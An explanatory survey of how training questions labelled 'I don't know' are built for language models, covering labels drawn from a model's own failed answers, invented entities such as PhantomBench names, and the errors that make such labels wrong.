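# Unknown examples for training language models to say "I don't know": how they are made and why their labels hold

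## What makes an "I don't know" label correct

A large language model is a program that generates text using patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Pretraining adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model predicts the next word of its training text well. In post-training, developers turn this base model into an assistant that follows instructions. The model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can recall from its weights, without a search engine or a supplied document. When asked about a fact it lacks, a model tends to invent a plausible answer and state it in the same tone as a correct one. Developers can counter this by including post-training questions whose correct response is "I don't know". They have to be sure that the model cannot answer these questions, because otherwise the training teaches it to say "I don't know" to questions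 it can answer.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. Each answer is a hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Answering "I don't know" would have been an abstention.

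The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer, including hedged half-answers and refusals of harmful requests. In its scheme, a system abstains when the question scores too low on answerability, when the model's confidence in its response is too low, or when the question or response conflicts with human values. Training a model to admit ignorance concerns only answerability and confidence, so abstention there means only declining to answer because the model doesn't know the answer or the question has none.

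### Why ordinary training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues trace the guessing to both stages of training. A birthday follows no pattern, so a model cannot work it out from other facts. Their analysis implies that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining text, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. Post-training could repair this, but most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or an "I don't know". Under that scoring, even a guess with a 1 in 365 chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention.

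Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), usually the first step of post-training, trains the model to reproduce given target responses. In ordinary SFT data, nearly every target is a full answer. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) points out that such a target teaches the model both how to respond to that kind of request and which facts to state. If the facts are missing from its weights, the model can fit the target only by producing a specific-looking claim that it has no knowledge to support, and it learns to do the same on new questions. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) states that Microsoft's model phi-4 would almost never admit to ignorance without countermeasures.

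Becker and colleagues isolated the effect with Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba. They built training sets from the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals, and varied the share of factual claims in the answers that the base model could already recall. Then they asked each trained model for 500 short biographies. The model trained on answers with only recallable claims declined 214 of them, and Wikipedia supported 51.8% of the claims in the rest. The model trained on answers with only claims the base model could not recall declined 4, and support fell to 39.1%. Both sets contained the same number of refusals, so the refusals had almost no effect on the second model while the other answers trained it to invent claims. The gap in refusals is very large, but this is one base model and one dataset, and the number of claims per training answer also differed.

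Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that the more previously unknown facts Google's PaLM 2-S fitted during fine-tuning, the worse it did on held-out questions, in a nearly linear relation. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reinterprets such losses as forgetting, in which fitting new facts degrades the old ones. The dispute matters less for abstention training, because "I don't know" gives the model no new fact to learn.

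Developers also use preference training and reinforcement learning (RL). Preference training, commonly by direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses with one marked better. RL scores the model's own responses and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The contest entry *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) shows how "I don't know" fits into all three methods. In SFT it is the target for questions that the system cannot answer. In DPO it is the better response when the alternative is a hallucination, and the worse one when the alternative is correct. In RL the reward is 0 for "I don't know", +k for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. Answering with probability p of being right therefore gives an average reward of kp − (1 − p), which is higher than the reward for abstaining only if p exceeds 1/(k + 1). At k = 1 the model should answer when it is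 more likely right than wrong. For SFT and DPO, someone must first sort the questions by whether the system can answer them, and this sorting can be wrong.

### Three reasons a model cannot answer

An unknown example is a training question whose target response is an abstention. Its label is correct if the model being trained cannot answer the question and what the target response says is true. *Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) contrasts this with training a model to be harmless, where people decide what counts as harmful. Whether a question is "known" depends on the model, so a label can be right for one model and wrong for its successor.

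**No answer exists.** The question may contain a false premise, omit a quantity needed for the solution, or concern something nobody has found out. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "model-agnostic unknown" for what lies beyond human knowledge. These labels hold for every model, but those based on human ignorance can become wrong if research finds the answer.

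**An answer exists, but this model never learned it.** The survey's formal test is that every phrasing of the question leaves the probability of the correct answer below a threshold. Nobody can try every phrasing, so in practice researchers sample. Gekhman and colleagues prompted PaLM 2-S with ten different sets of worked examples and took the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. Asked where Benedict is located, the model produced Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, among others, and never the reference answer, Hubbard County. (Several American places are called Benedict, so a mismatch with one reference answer is weaker evidence than it looks.)

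**The model learned the answer but recalls it unreliably.** When PaLM 2-S was asked what kind of work Scott McGrew does, its top answers included film director and actor but never the correct answer, "journalist", which appeared only in the random samples. Recall can also depend on the direction of the question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that can answer where Oasis played their first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked which famous band played its first gig there.

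A wrong answer doesn't show whether the model never learned a fact or learned it but cannot retrieve it. Calderon and colleagues distinguish the two cases by giving the model the Wikipedia passage the fact came from, cut off just before the missing name, and checking whether it can supply the name. They count a fact as encoded if the model is right in more than half of its gradable responses to such a prompt. By this test, frontier models including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but they failed to recall 25–33% of them without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. With such reasoning, models recalled 40–65% of the facts that they had encoded but could not recall directly.

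Those facts all come from Wikipedia, which pretraining probably covers well, so the figures are weak evidence about private or obscure matters. But when a large model gets a well-documented fact wrong, it is now more likely to have failed to recall the fact than never to have learned it. A label collected with reasoning off may also not hold for the same model with reasoning on.

### What the target sentence asserts

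Even when abstaining is right, the sentence that expresses it can be false. Four common targets make four different claims.

"I have no record of X" is a claim about the model, so a developer can support it by testing the model or searching its training data. If the model has encoded the fact but fails to retrieve it, the claim is strictly false, and "I can't recall this reliably" would be true instead.

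According to *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026), failing to find X justifies the claim that X does not exist only if the evidence is complete for the scope it covers, S(E), and the scope of the question, S(q), lies within S(E). Suppose someone asks whether any paper in any track of a conference had "calibrated retrieval" in its title. A complete index of the whole conference with no such title justifies a "no". Neither a complete index of the main track nor the top twenty search results would be enough.

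A model's memory fails this condition for almost any question about existence, because it is partial and nobody knows exactly what it covers. The checks that dataset builders run also fail it, though less severely. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, generated names such as "Methods in Intelligent Human", an imaginary conference, and kept those with no exact match in Dolma, a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OLMo-7B was pretrained on Dolma, so the lack of a match is close to direct proof that "I have no record of X" is correct for that model. It is good but incomplete proof that no such conference ever met, since Dolma is not a register of conferences. Some builders accept the stronger claim anyway. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel (2026), in *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models*, use target answers stating that a term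 does not exist, after searches in several engines. The fact-checking instructions in *LLMpedia* (2026) are more cautious and require the verdict "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence does not address the claim.

The difference matters most when a model is asked about something real that it has never encountered. In January 2026, hours after the United States captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, the magazine Wired asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT's output began "That didn't happen", according to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). That version had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, meaning that its training data contained little or nothing from after that date. "I have no record of this" would have been true. The article attributes much of the error to the software that decides when to search the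 web, because ChatGPT did search two days after the attack and answered correctly. Since a search can supply what the model lacks, "cannot answer" here means cannot answer from the weights alone.

Checking the answer "This is after my cutoff" requires the date of the event and the model's training cutoff. If the event came before the cutoff and the model fails to recall it, the model is right to abstain but gives the wrong reason.

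"Nobody knows" means that no human has the answer at a given time. It fits the origin of the universe, one of the examples in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). The paper also counts purely subjective questions as unanswerable, but "nobody knows" is an odd answer to a question of taste because there is no hidden fact to discover.

A bare "I don't know" avoids most of these problems because it asserts very little, but it also tells the user very little. *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024) instead trains models to explain why a question has no answer. The explanation is more useful, though it gives the dataset builder more to verify.

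### The two labelling errors

If a builder labels a known question "unknown", the model is trained to decline a question it could have answered correctly. This habit, called over-refusal, can spread to other questions. Yang and colleagues measure it as the share of questions that the model answered correctly before the training and declines afterwards. If the builder labels an unknown question "known", the target is a factual answer, which teaches the model to guess, as ordinary SFT does. Either error also weakens the link the training is meant to teach, between what the model can recall and what its targets reward.

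When a model recalls a fact unreliably, no label cleanly avoids both errors. Yang and colleagues sample several responses to each question and, in their simplest method, count the question as known if the proportion of correct responses reaches a threshold. With a low threshold, the Scott McGrew question counts as known, and the model learns to answer a question it usually gets wrong. With a high threshold, the question counts as unknown, and the model learns to say "I don't know" about a fact it partly knows. Questions with no answer avoid this problem, which is a large part of their appeal.

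Even if every label is correct, a model that abstained on everything would perfectly fit a training set made up only of unknown examples. Builders therefore add closely matched questions that the model can answer, so that it learns the difference. For example, Jung and Gonen invented the term "entermolecule chemistry" by replacing one word of "nuclear chemistry". A question about the real term could serve as the answerable counterpart to the same question about the invented one. Builders also need to check that the model can answer the counterpart, since training it to answer a question it can't would teach it to guess.

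Unknown examples come from seven main generator families. Each family pairs a method of producing questions with a reason the model cannot answer them.

| Source | Example question | Why the model cannot answer | Without search, the label holds for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own failures | What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? | Repeated attempts give wrong dates | The model tested |
| Invented entities | When did the conference Methods in Intelligent Human first take place? | The name refers to nothing real | Every model |
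| Attributes a subject cannot have | What is the capital city of the Pacific Ocean? | Oceans have no capitals | Every model |
| Events after the training data ends | On what day did the United States capture Nicolás Maduro? | The event is later than the data | Models with a cutoff before January 2026 |
| Over-specific queries | How many people entered the Louvre between 2 and 3 p.m. on 14 March 1987? | The training text almost certainly lacks the figure | Nearly every model |
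| Problems with information removed | A train runs between two towns at 60 km/h. How long does the journey take? | The distance is missing | Every model |
| Questions nobody can answer | What, if anything, came before the Big Bang? | Scientists have no agreed answer | Every model, until someone finds out |

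## Questions the model itself gets wrong

The most direct way to find questions a model cannot answer is to ask it questions with reference answers, usually trivia, and keep the ones it gets wrong. The developer then replaces the answers to those questions in the training data with "I don't know". Because the labels come from testing the same model the developer will train, this method is the standard for judging constructed questions.

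A wrong response suggests, but does not prove, that the model lacks the answer. Published versions of the method differ mainly in how many responses they collect for each question and how many must be wrong for the question to count as unknown.

### From one response to ten

In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) asked the model each training question once. They put the question in a "certain" set if the response matched the reference answer and in an "uncertain" set if it did not. In every training example, the reference answer is followed by the question "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" and then by "I am sure" for the certain set or "I am unsure" for the uncertain one. The trained model therefore still answers every question but also states whether it is sure, and a developer can turn "I am unsure" into an abstention.

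They trained three early open models (OpenLLaMA-3B, LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B). The data included ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model is most confident about the answers it gets right. On MMLU subjects that appeared in the training data, LLaMA-13B scored 68.9, against 51.9 after ordinary fine-tuning. On ParaRel, the gain was under half a point for familiar topics, and on unfamiliar ones LLaMA-7B scored 74.6, against 78.1 after ordinary fine-tuning.

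The trained models also refused 87–99% of the unanswerable questions from three datasets, while the original models, told that they could refuse, refused 2–28%. These tests included no answerable questions, so a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) later applied R-Tuning to Llama 3.2-3B, using different training data, and tested it on both kinds of question. On NEC, one of the three datasets, the model expressed ignorance on every unanswerable question and on 94% of the answerable ones.

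In a variant, Zhang and colleagues replaced the answer in the uncertain targets with a stock phrase. LLaMA-13B then answered 44% of the questions on familiar ParaRel topics and got 87% of those right, so it answered 38% of all the questions correctly. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered all of them and got 67% right. The stock phrases were also often false. For example, when asked where Blaine Willenborg was born, the trained model used one of the 16 phrases, "It is not known", although the reference answer is Miami.

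In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) used 87,622 questions from TriviaQA, a standard trivia set, to build an "I don't know" (Idk) dataset for Llama-2-7b-chat, a small chat model from Meta. They collected ten of the model's responses to each question. By default, a question counts as known only if all ten are correct, though this threshold can be lowered. The target answer for a known question is one of the model's own correct responses, so the target introduces no new fact. The target for an unknown question is a fixed sentence saying that the model doesn't know the answer. By the default standard, the model knew 45% of the 11,313 test questions.

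They compared several ways of using the data. For DPO, they first fine-tuned the model on half of the dataset and then sampled its responses to the other half. They ranked the refusal below correct responses to known questions and above incorrect responses to unknown ones.

| Method | Correct answers | Correct refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt telling the model to admit ignorance | 37.4% | 29.6% | 66.9% |
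| SFT | 28.6% | 46.2% | 74.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 39.3% | 38.6% | 77.9% |

SFT raised the total but lost many correct answers. The model refused 43% of the questions it had answered correctly ten times out of ten. DPO recovered most of them, probably because its pairs directly penalise refusing a question the model could have answered. DPO's advantage did not carry over to Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, where SFT alone reached 69.9% and DPO 66.5%.

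### The phi-4 recipe

Microsoft's developers combined both kinds of unknown example, the model's failures and constructed questions, in post-training phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights released in December 2024. As the *Phi-4 Technical Report* describes, they started from trivia questions such as those in TriviaQA and ran phi-4 several times on each to estimate its chance of answering correctly. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then wrote four items for every question:

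- a correct answer;
- a refusal to answer;
- a "bogus" variant of the question that is impossible to answer;
- a refusal to answer the bogus variant.

For the refusal, GPT-4o was told to imagine a model that does not know the answer, cannot look anything up and would rather admit this than guess. The refusal could include related facts that such a model might know. For the bogus variant, GPT-4o had to replace a person, date or place while keeping the question plausible. The prompt's example replaced Amelia Earhart with Edgar Greenwood in "When did Amelia Earhart cross the Atlantic Ocean?" The prompt ruled out silly or obviously fictional questions and required GPT-4o to rate the quality of its result from 1 to 5.

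The developers turned these items into training data by fixed rules:

| Stage | Question | phi-4's attempts | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Original | Usually right | The correct answer |
| SFT | Original | Usually wrong | The refusal |
| SFT | Bogus | Not considered | The refusal |
| DPO | Original | Right at least sometimes | Correct answer preferred to refusal |
| DPO | Original | Wrong at least sometimes | Refusal preferred to wrong answer |

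If phi-4 answers a question correctly in one attempt out of five, the SFT rule makes the target a refusal. The DPO rules produce two pairs from the same question, one ranking a correct answer above a refusal and the other ranking a refusal above a wrong answer. This ranking is right for any question, so the DPO data needs no threshold between known and unknown questions. The DPO pairs used only the first five tokens of each response, which are often enough to show whether the model will answer or decline.

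The labels on the bogus questions are less certain. The prompt asked for questions that either have an invalid answer or have one that hardly anyone could know. Another of its examples asks how many times Earhart crossed the English Channel. She was a real person, so a biographer might be able to work out the number. A real Edgar Greenwood may also have crossed the Atlantic. The recipe assigns a refusal to every bogus question without testing phi-4 on it. A target response of "I don't know" is very likely to be true, but a claim that the event never happened might be false.

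Examples about unknown questions and safety together made up only about 5% of the pairs in the second of phi-4's two DPO post-training rounds (43,842 of about 842,000).

The developers measured the effect with SimpleQA, a benchmark of obscure facts on which small models get only 5–10% right. The report gives the example of a hypothetical model that always guesses and gets 6% right and 94% wrong. After training, it might get 3% right and 3% wrong and refuse the other 94%. Training would then have removed half of the correct answers, some of which were lucky guesses, and 91 of every 94 errors. The usual SimpleQA score would still fall, because it is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. Both are 6% before training, so the score is 6%. Afterwards they are 3% and 50%, which gives about 5.7%. If each correct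 answer earned a point and each error lost one, the score per hundred questions would instead rise from −88 to 0.

The real phi-4 also declined more and more SimpleQA questions as post-training went on, and its final score of 3.0 was lower than the base model's. But it still sometimes invented a biography when asked "Who is X?" about a plausible but unknown name, even though its training had included many questions with swapped names.

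### How many of the labels are wrong

If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, the chance that n independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^n. For a model that is right 20% of the time, the chance of ten failures in ten samples is 0.8^10, or about 11%. When that happens, a builder who treats ten failures as proof that the model doesn't know the answer will train it to say "I don't know" to a question it sometimes answers correctly.

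| True success rate | 1 sample | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 10% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The formula assumes that the samples are independent. If the wording of the prompt causes the model to fail, repeating the prompt will repeat the failure, and the true error will be larger than the formula gives.

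Training a model to say "I don't know" to a question it usually gets wrong can lose a correct answer. If the wrong responses are scattered over many different names, the correct answer can still be the most likely response. A deployed model that always gives its most likely response could then get the question right every time.

Stricter thresholds wrongly mark more questions as unknown. The default threshold of Cheng and colleagues requires ten correct answers out of ten. A model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time meets it with probability 0.95^10, or about 60%, so the threshold marks about 40% of such questions as unknown. Cheng and colleagues chose it for simplicity, and lower thresholds produced more correct answers. Phi-4's SFT rule instead splits questions at a 50% success rate. Over ten samples, a question with a 20% success rate would pass as "usually right" less than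 1% of the time. Most of the doubtful labels are for questions near 50%, where either label is defensible.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. A model that knows nothing about a four-option question still gets it right a quarter of the time, and R-Tuning would then add "I am sure" to its answer. OpenLLaMA-3B scored 21–25% on MMLU before training, no better than chance, so nearly all of its "I am sure" labels on MMLU must have come from luck. Its average precision after R-Tuning stayed at about 25. Repeated sampling doesn't help if one correct answer is enough to label a question as known. On a question with two possible answers, such as which of two plant genera has more species, a model that guesses will be right at least once in five attempts 97% of the time.

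Labels also depend on the method used to decide whether a response matches the reference. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* compares three methods with the judgement of one human annotator on 500 responses to 100 questions, split evenly between HaluEval, a general set, and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Exact matching, which rejects any difference in wording, agreed with the annotator on 63% of the HaluEval responses and 71% of the MedQA responses. ROUGE, which measures overlap in wording, agreed on 82% and 84%. A language model used as a judge agreed on 93% and 94%.

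These differences change the training data a great deal. On SciQ, a set of school-level science questions, exact matching marked all five of Llama 3.2-3B's answers wrong on 40% of the questions, while the model judge did so on only 14%. The judge therefore accepted at least one answer to 64% or more of the questions where exact matching had accepted none. The model trained on the exact-match labels cast doubt on 19% of its correct SciQ answers, compared with 4% for the model trained on the judge's labels. The same judge also scored the final test, which may favour the model trained on its labels, but a gap this large probably reflects a real improvement.

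Even accurate labels can go out of date during training. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, first fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B-Instruct on questions it already answered well. Its chance of answering correctly rose on 69% of the MMLU questions where that chance had started below 50%. A higher chance doesn't always mean that the model now answers correctly, but some "I don't know" targets will be wrong by the time the model trains on them.

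They call this a dynamic conflict. They also describe a static conflict, in which the model represents two questions almost identically but the labels disagree. In their example, a model correctly places O'Hare airport in Chicago but also places Chicago Rockford airport there, when the reference answer is Rockford. The target for the first question is then "Chicago" and the target for the second is "I don't know", and training on the second can make the model refuse the first as well. Their method, CRaFT, reduces both conflicts by dropping failed questions on which the model improves during the preliminary training. From the rest, it keeps the failures with the least consistent responses and the successes with the most consistent ones. In *GRAIT*, Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trace the same spread of refusals to gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the model's parameters.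 A refusal example can make refusal more likely on known questions as well as unknown ones, so they give more weight to the examples that mainly affect unknown questions.

### Grading how well the model knows each answer

A yes/no label discards most of the information from repeated sampling. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* keeps the proportion of correct responses as a score, which sets how much each question counts in its knowledge-weighted fine-tuning. It asks the model each question five times, with three different worked examples in the prompt each time, so that the score depends less on any one prompt. With five samples, the weight is (5 × score + 1)/6, so a question that the model always answers correctly counts six times as much as one that it never answers correctly.

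The decision to express ignorance is still binary. If the score is zero, the target is the reference answer followed by a special marker meaning "I don't know". Otherwise, the target is the answer alone. With only five samples, a question the model sometimes answers correctly can score zero by chance. On HaluEval, Llama 3.2-3B scored zero on 47.7% of the questions and got exactly one response right on another 13.1%. If the questions with one correct response all had a true success rate of 20%, about ten of the 47.7 percentage points would be questions with the same rate that scored zero by chance, or roughly a fifth of the questions that received the marker.

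The main gain was in over-refusal, counted here as correct answers that carry the marker.

| Test set | R-Tuning | Knowledge-weighted, all questions weighted equally | Knowledge-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 22% | 11% |
| MedQA | 75% | 42% | 22% |
| SciQ | 44% | 8% | 4% |

The middle column uses the same zero-score labels without the graded weights. Most of the improvement over R-Tuning on SciQ therefore came from better labels, while on the other two sets adding the weights halved what remained. Accuracy was at most two percentage points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning.

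The model also missed more of its errors. On SciQ, it attached the marker to 22% of its wrong answers, compared with 74% for R-Tuning. All of these results come from models with 3 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how larger models would behave.

If the target keeps the answer, the model still trains on facts it failed to recall, although at a sixth of the full weight. When it is unsure, it also gives the user an answer that is probably wrong, with a warning. The accuracy figures don't measure either drawback. Replacing the whole answer with the marker would be a true abstention, but in the same experiments doing so cut the share of MedQA questions answered correctly from 18.5% to 7.5%.

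### Particular facts or a general skill

Another objection is that even a correct label ties abstention to a particular fact. A question about Blaine Willenborg's birthplace is worded the same way as one about someone the model knows well, so a model could fit the training data by memorising which questions to refuse, or by learning that unfamiliar names and certain topics usually go with a refusal. Invented terms, as in the dataset HypoTermInstruct, largely avoid this because there is no real fact to tie the refusal to.

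The argument for using questions the model itself gets wrong is that only they show where its knowledge stops. Invented terms can't show this, because they lie outside every model's knowledge. To test whether the source of the labels matters, Cheng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7b-chat on its own labels and on labels from two other models. With its own labels, 74.8% of its responses were correct answers or correct refusals. The figure was 69.0% with labels from Mistral-7B and 61.9% with labels from Baichuan2-7B. Both of the other models had failed more questions, so part of the drop came from a larger share of refusals in the training data rather than a mismatch in knowledge.

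Results on new questions also count against pure memorisation. In the knowledge-weighted experiments, the trained model used the marker less often on test questions that the base model had answered more reliably, although it had never trained on those questions. It could still have learned which topics are hard for models in general. Cheng and colleagues found that their model, trained only on trivia, refused 98% of questions about artificial entities, but a prompt alone had already reached 92%, so little of that result can be credited to the training.

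The skill did not extend to every kind of unanswerable question. SelfAware is a test set that mixes ordinary factual questions with ones that have no definite answer. On it, the knowledge-weighted model used its marker on 42% of the answerable questions and only 16% of the unanswerable ones. Many of the answerable questions were probably beyond such a small model, so the 42% is not all over-refusal. The 16% is a clearer failure, and a likely reason for it is that every training question had a reference answer.

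## Invented terms and entities

A question about something that doesn't exist has no correct answer for a model to recall, so a developer can label it "unknown" without testing the model. A program can produce thousands of such questions on any subject. The hard part is choosing a name that doesn't belong to a real thing but looks real enough that the model can't just learn to refuse odd-looking words.

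### Ways to make up a name

The simplest method joins random syllables. In *Empirical influence functions to understand the logic of fine-tuning*, Matelsky, Ungar and Kording (2024) studied how a single new sentence changes Phi-3, a small Microsoft model. They needed sentences about things unknown to Phi-3, such as "a klarbu is a pimjon". Their program joined two to five compatible syllables, so it could produce "klarbu" but not "klrb". It ignored which letter sequences are common in Phi-3's vocabulary, because names built from common sequences are more likely to exist already. Matelsky and colleagues only spot-checked the names, but they averaged each experiment over ten sets of them, so one real word would have had little effect. A training set needs a stricter check, because any real word that is missed stays in it with the wrong label.

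Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*, took names for invented animals, sports, foods, countries and medicines from an online fantasy-name generator. They put these names into 10–15 question templates per category to make 2,078 unanswerable questions, and used real names to make 2,072 answerable counterparts. This set, NEC (non-existent concepts), is part of their benchmark UnknownBench.

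For another part, RefuNQ, Liu and colleagues took 3,000 real Google queries from Natural Questions and replaced a random noun in each with a name from NEC. "Who invented the telephone?" might become "Who invented the klarbu?", which has no answer. But the question doesn't always depend on the replaced noun. "Which city hosted the Olympics in the klarbu of 2012?" is odd, but the answer is still London. They therefore checked by hand whether the questions were answerable. Phi-4's bogus questions avoid this problem by replacing something the question depends on.

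Names built from pieces of real words look less like fantasy. For PhantomBench, Jung and Gonen collected the common prefixes and suffixes in medical, scientific and legal vocabulary. Their program cuts each word at its longest matching prefix or suffix and joins the front of one word to the back of another. "Enteric" and "macromolecule" become "entermolecule", and other blends include the imaginary medicines "Airsicol" and "Clutterine". The program then replaces half of the words in a real term with either blends or ordinary words from other terms. Using ordinary words produces phrases made entirely of real words, such as "hemophilia lymphoma".

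*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) generates new names for each evaluation so that models can't memorise the test. For the set MixedEntities, a program swaps words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria or medicines, which produces invented species such as *Penapis lusitanica*. For GeneratedEntities, language models invent businesses, events and product brands, including a Hong Kong bookshop named Storyhouse. Chester, England, has a real arts centre called Storyhouse, so this label depends on the words "in Hong Kong". Models often recognise that names they made up are fictional, so two models invent the names and a third combines them to reduce this bias.

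### How PhantomBench invents a conference

PhantomBench makes names of events, places and creative works by recombining pieces of real ones. The imaginary conference "Methods in Intelligent Human" came about as follows:

1. Jung and Gonen downloaded about 300,000 events from Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, and sorted them into categories such as conferences, festivals and elections.
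2. The program put every name in lower case and replaced numbers with a placeholder. Otherwise, an event that recurs every few years, such as the Winter Olympics, would dominate the counts.
3. Within each category, it counted sequences of two or three words. The most frequent became patterns. For conferences, one of these was "Methods in", which also occurs in the real name "Computational Methods in Systems Biology".
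4. It collected less frequent words and sequences as the distinctive part of a name, leaving out any that contained a number or a word such as "of" or "the". One of these was "Intelligent Human".
5. It joined the two. "Methods in" ends in a preposition, so the distinctive part went after it. If a pattern has no preposition or article at either end, the program attaches a distinctive part to each side with a probability of 30%.
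6. It searched the text collection Dolma for the full name and kept the name because it found no match.

The same steps also produced "Hama Battle of Fort" and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships". Two fluent English speakers rated samples of invented and rare real names on five-point scales. Invented entities scored 2.64 for how specific they seemed, against 3.62 for real ones. A model trained on such names might learn to refuse clumsy phrases instead of unfamiliar ones. The ratings showed no significant difference between invented and real terms, but this is weak evidence because the samples were small, the raters hardly agreed about which terms were plausible, and fluency in English isn't enough to tell "hemophilia lymphoma" from a rare disease.

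### Checking that nobody uses the name

The Dolma search is case-sensitive, so Jung and Gonen search for each name as generated, in all capitals, with initial capitals and in lower case. They discard the name if any version matches. The search would still miss the same name written with a hyphen or with its words in a different order.

Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel's first benchmark, HypoTermQA, had 909 invented terms that had passed a search in a single engine. For HypoTermQA-Enhanced, they searched for the terms in Google, Bing, Brave and Dolma, including hyphenated and reordered forms. Only 676 passed, so the stricter check rejected about a quarter of them. Some of the rejected terms may have matched only a chance sequence of words, so the share with a real meaning may be smaller. Still, the result is a reason to doubt the names in GeneratedEntities, which Bang and colleagues checked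 only with Brave.

For MixedEntities, Bang and colleagues checked the swapped names against the databases that had supplied the originals and considered a web search unnecessary. They took species names from the Integrated Taxonomic Information System, which had just over 145,000 records. Biologists have named well over a million species, so a swapped name missing from the database could still belong to a real organism, though random swaps will rarely produce one.

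Dolma is similarly incomplete. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, more than six times Dolma's 2.3 trillion, and some of that text may include a name that Dolma lacks. This only slightly weakens the claim that the model can't answer. As Becker and colleagues point out, a fact must appear many times in the training data for a model to learn it reliably, and a name that never appears in Dolma is unlikely to be frequent in the rest.

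The claim that an invented entity doesn't exist is much easier to disprove. PhantomBench includes "Octave of Florian" as an imaginary holiday. An octave is an eight-day celebration of a church feast, and Florian is a real saint, so a parish dedicated to him may well have celebrated one. If so, a target response that denied the holiday's existence would be false.

The labels also become less reliable over time. Dolma's text ends in 2023, so the search can't find terms coined later. Publishing a dataset puts its invented names on the web, where developers may collect them to train later models. The obvious remedy is to generate new names, and PhantomBench and HalluLens both include a method for doing so.

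### Phrases a model can work out

Some phrases have a meaning even though nobody has used them. PhantomBench's invented terms include "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a drug against parasitic worms, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a doctor would take the phrase to mean dermatitis caused by levamisole, which is a known kind of side effect. If a model is asked what the phrase means, "I don't know" is a poor target because a sensible answer exists.

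PhantomBench's scoring only partly allows for this. It counts a response as an abstention if the model offers such a reading as a guess, but as a hallucination if the model states it as a definition.

The results suggest that models hallucinate more when they can guess a meaning from the parts of an invented name. Many of the invented disease names consist of real words, as in "hemophilia lymphoma", while another medical set consists mainly of single blended words such as "Clutterine". When asked what the names meant, six models hallucinated on an average of 47% of the disease names and 22% of the blended words. When asked for a date, which nobody can work out from the parts of a name, they hallucinated on an average of 21% and 18%. The gap nearly disappears for dates. Models may be more cautious with unfamiliar-looking words, but that doesn't explain why the gap depends on the question.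 A developer can avoid the problem by asking when or where something began, or by using invented words with no recognizable parts.

### How models respond to invented names

The full PhantomBench has 62,411 concepts: 36,901 terms and 25,510 entities. (The paper's text gives 25,890 entities, but its table adds up to 25,510, which fits the total.) Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on every concept. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each response was an abstention. The hallucination rate is the percentage of responses judged not to be abstentions.

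| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When? | Where? | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.0 | 13.8 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 7.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.8 | 14.1 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.2 | 24.5 | 12.5 | 20.8 | 16.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 22.8 | 50.5 | 23.7 | 38.5 | 33.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 46.5 | 86.7 | 76.7 | 83.5 | 73.3 |
| Average | 16.2 | 33.4 | 22.0 | 28.7 | 25.1 |

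Gemma 3 12B raises the averages a lot. Without it, they fall to 10.2% for questions about existence and 22.8% for questions about meaning, but the second is still more than twice the first. A question such as "Where did X take place?" presupposes that X happened, and models tend to answer as if it did.

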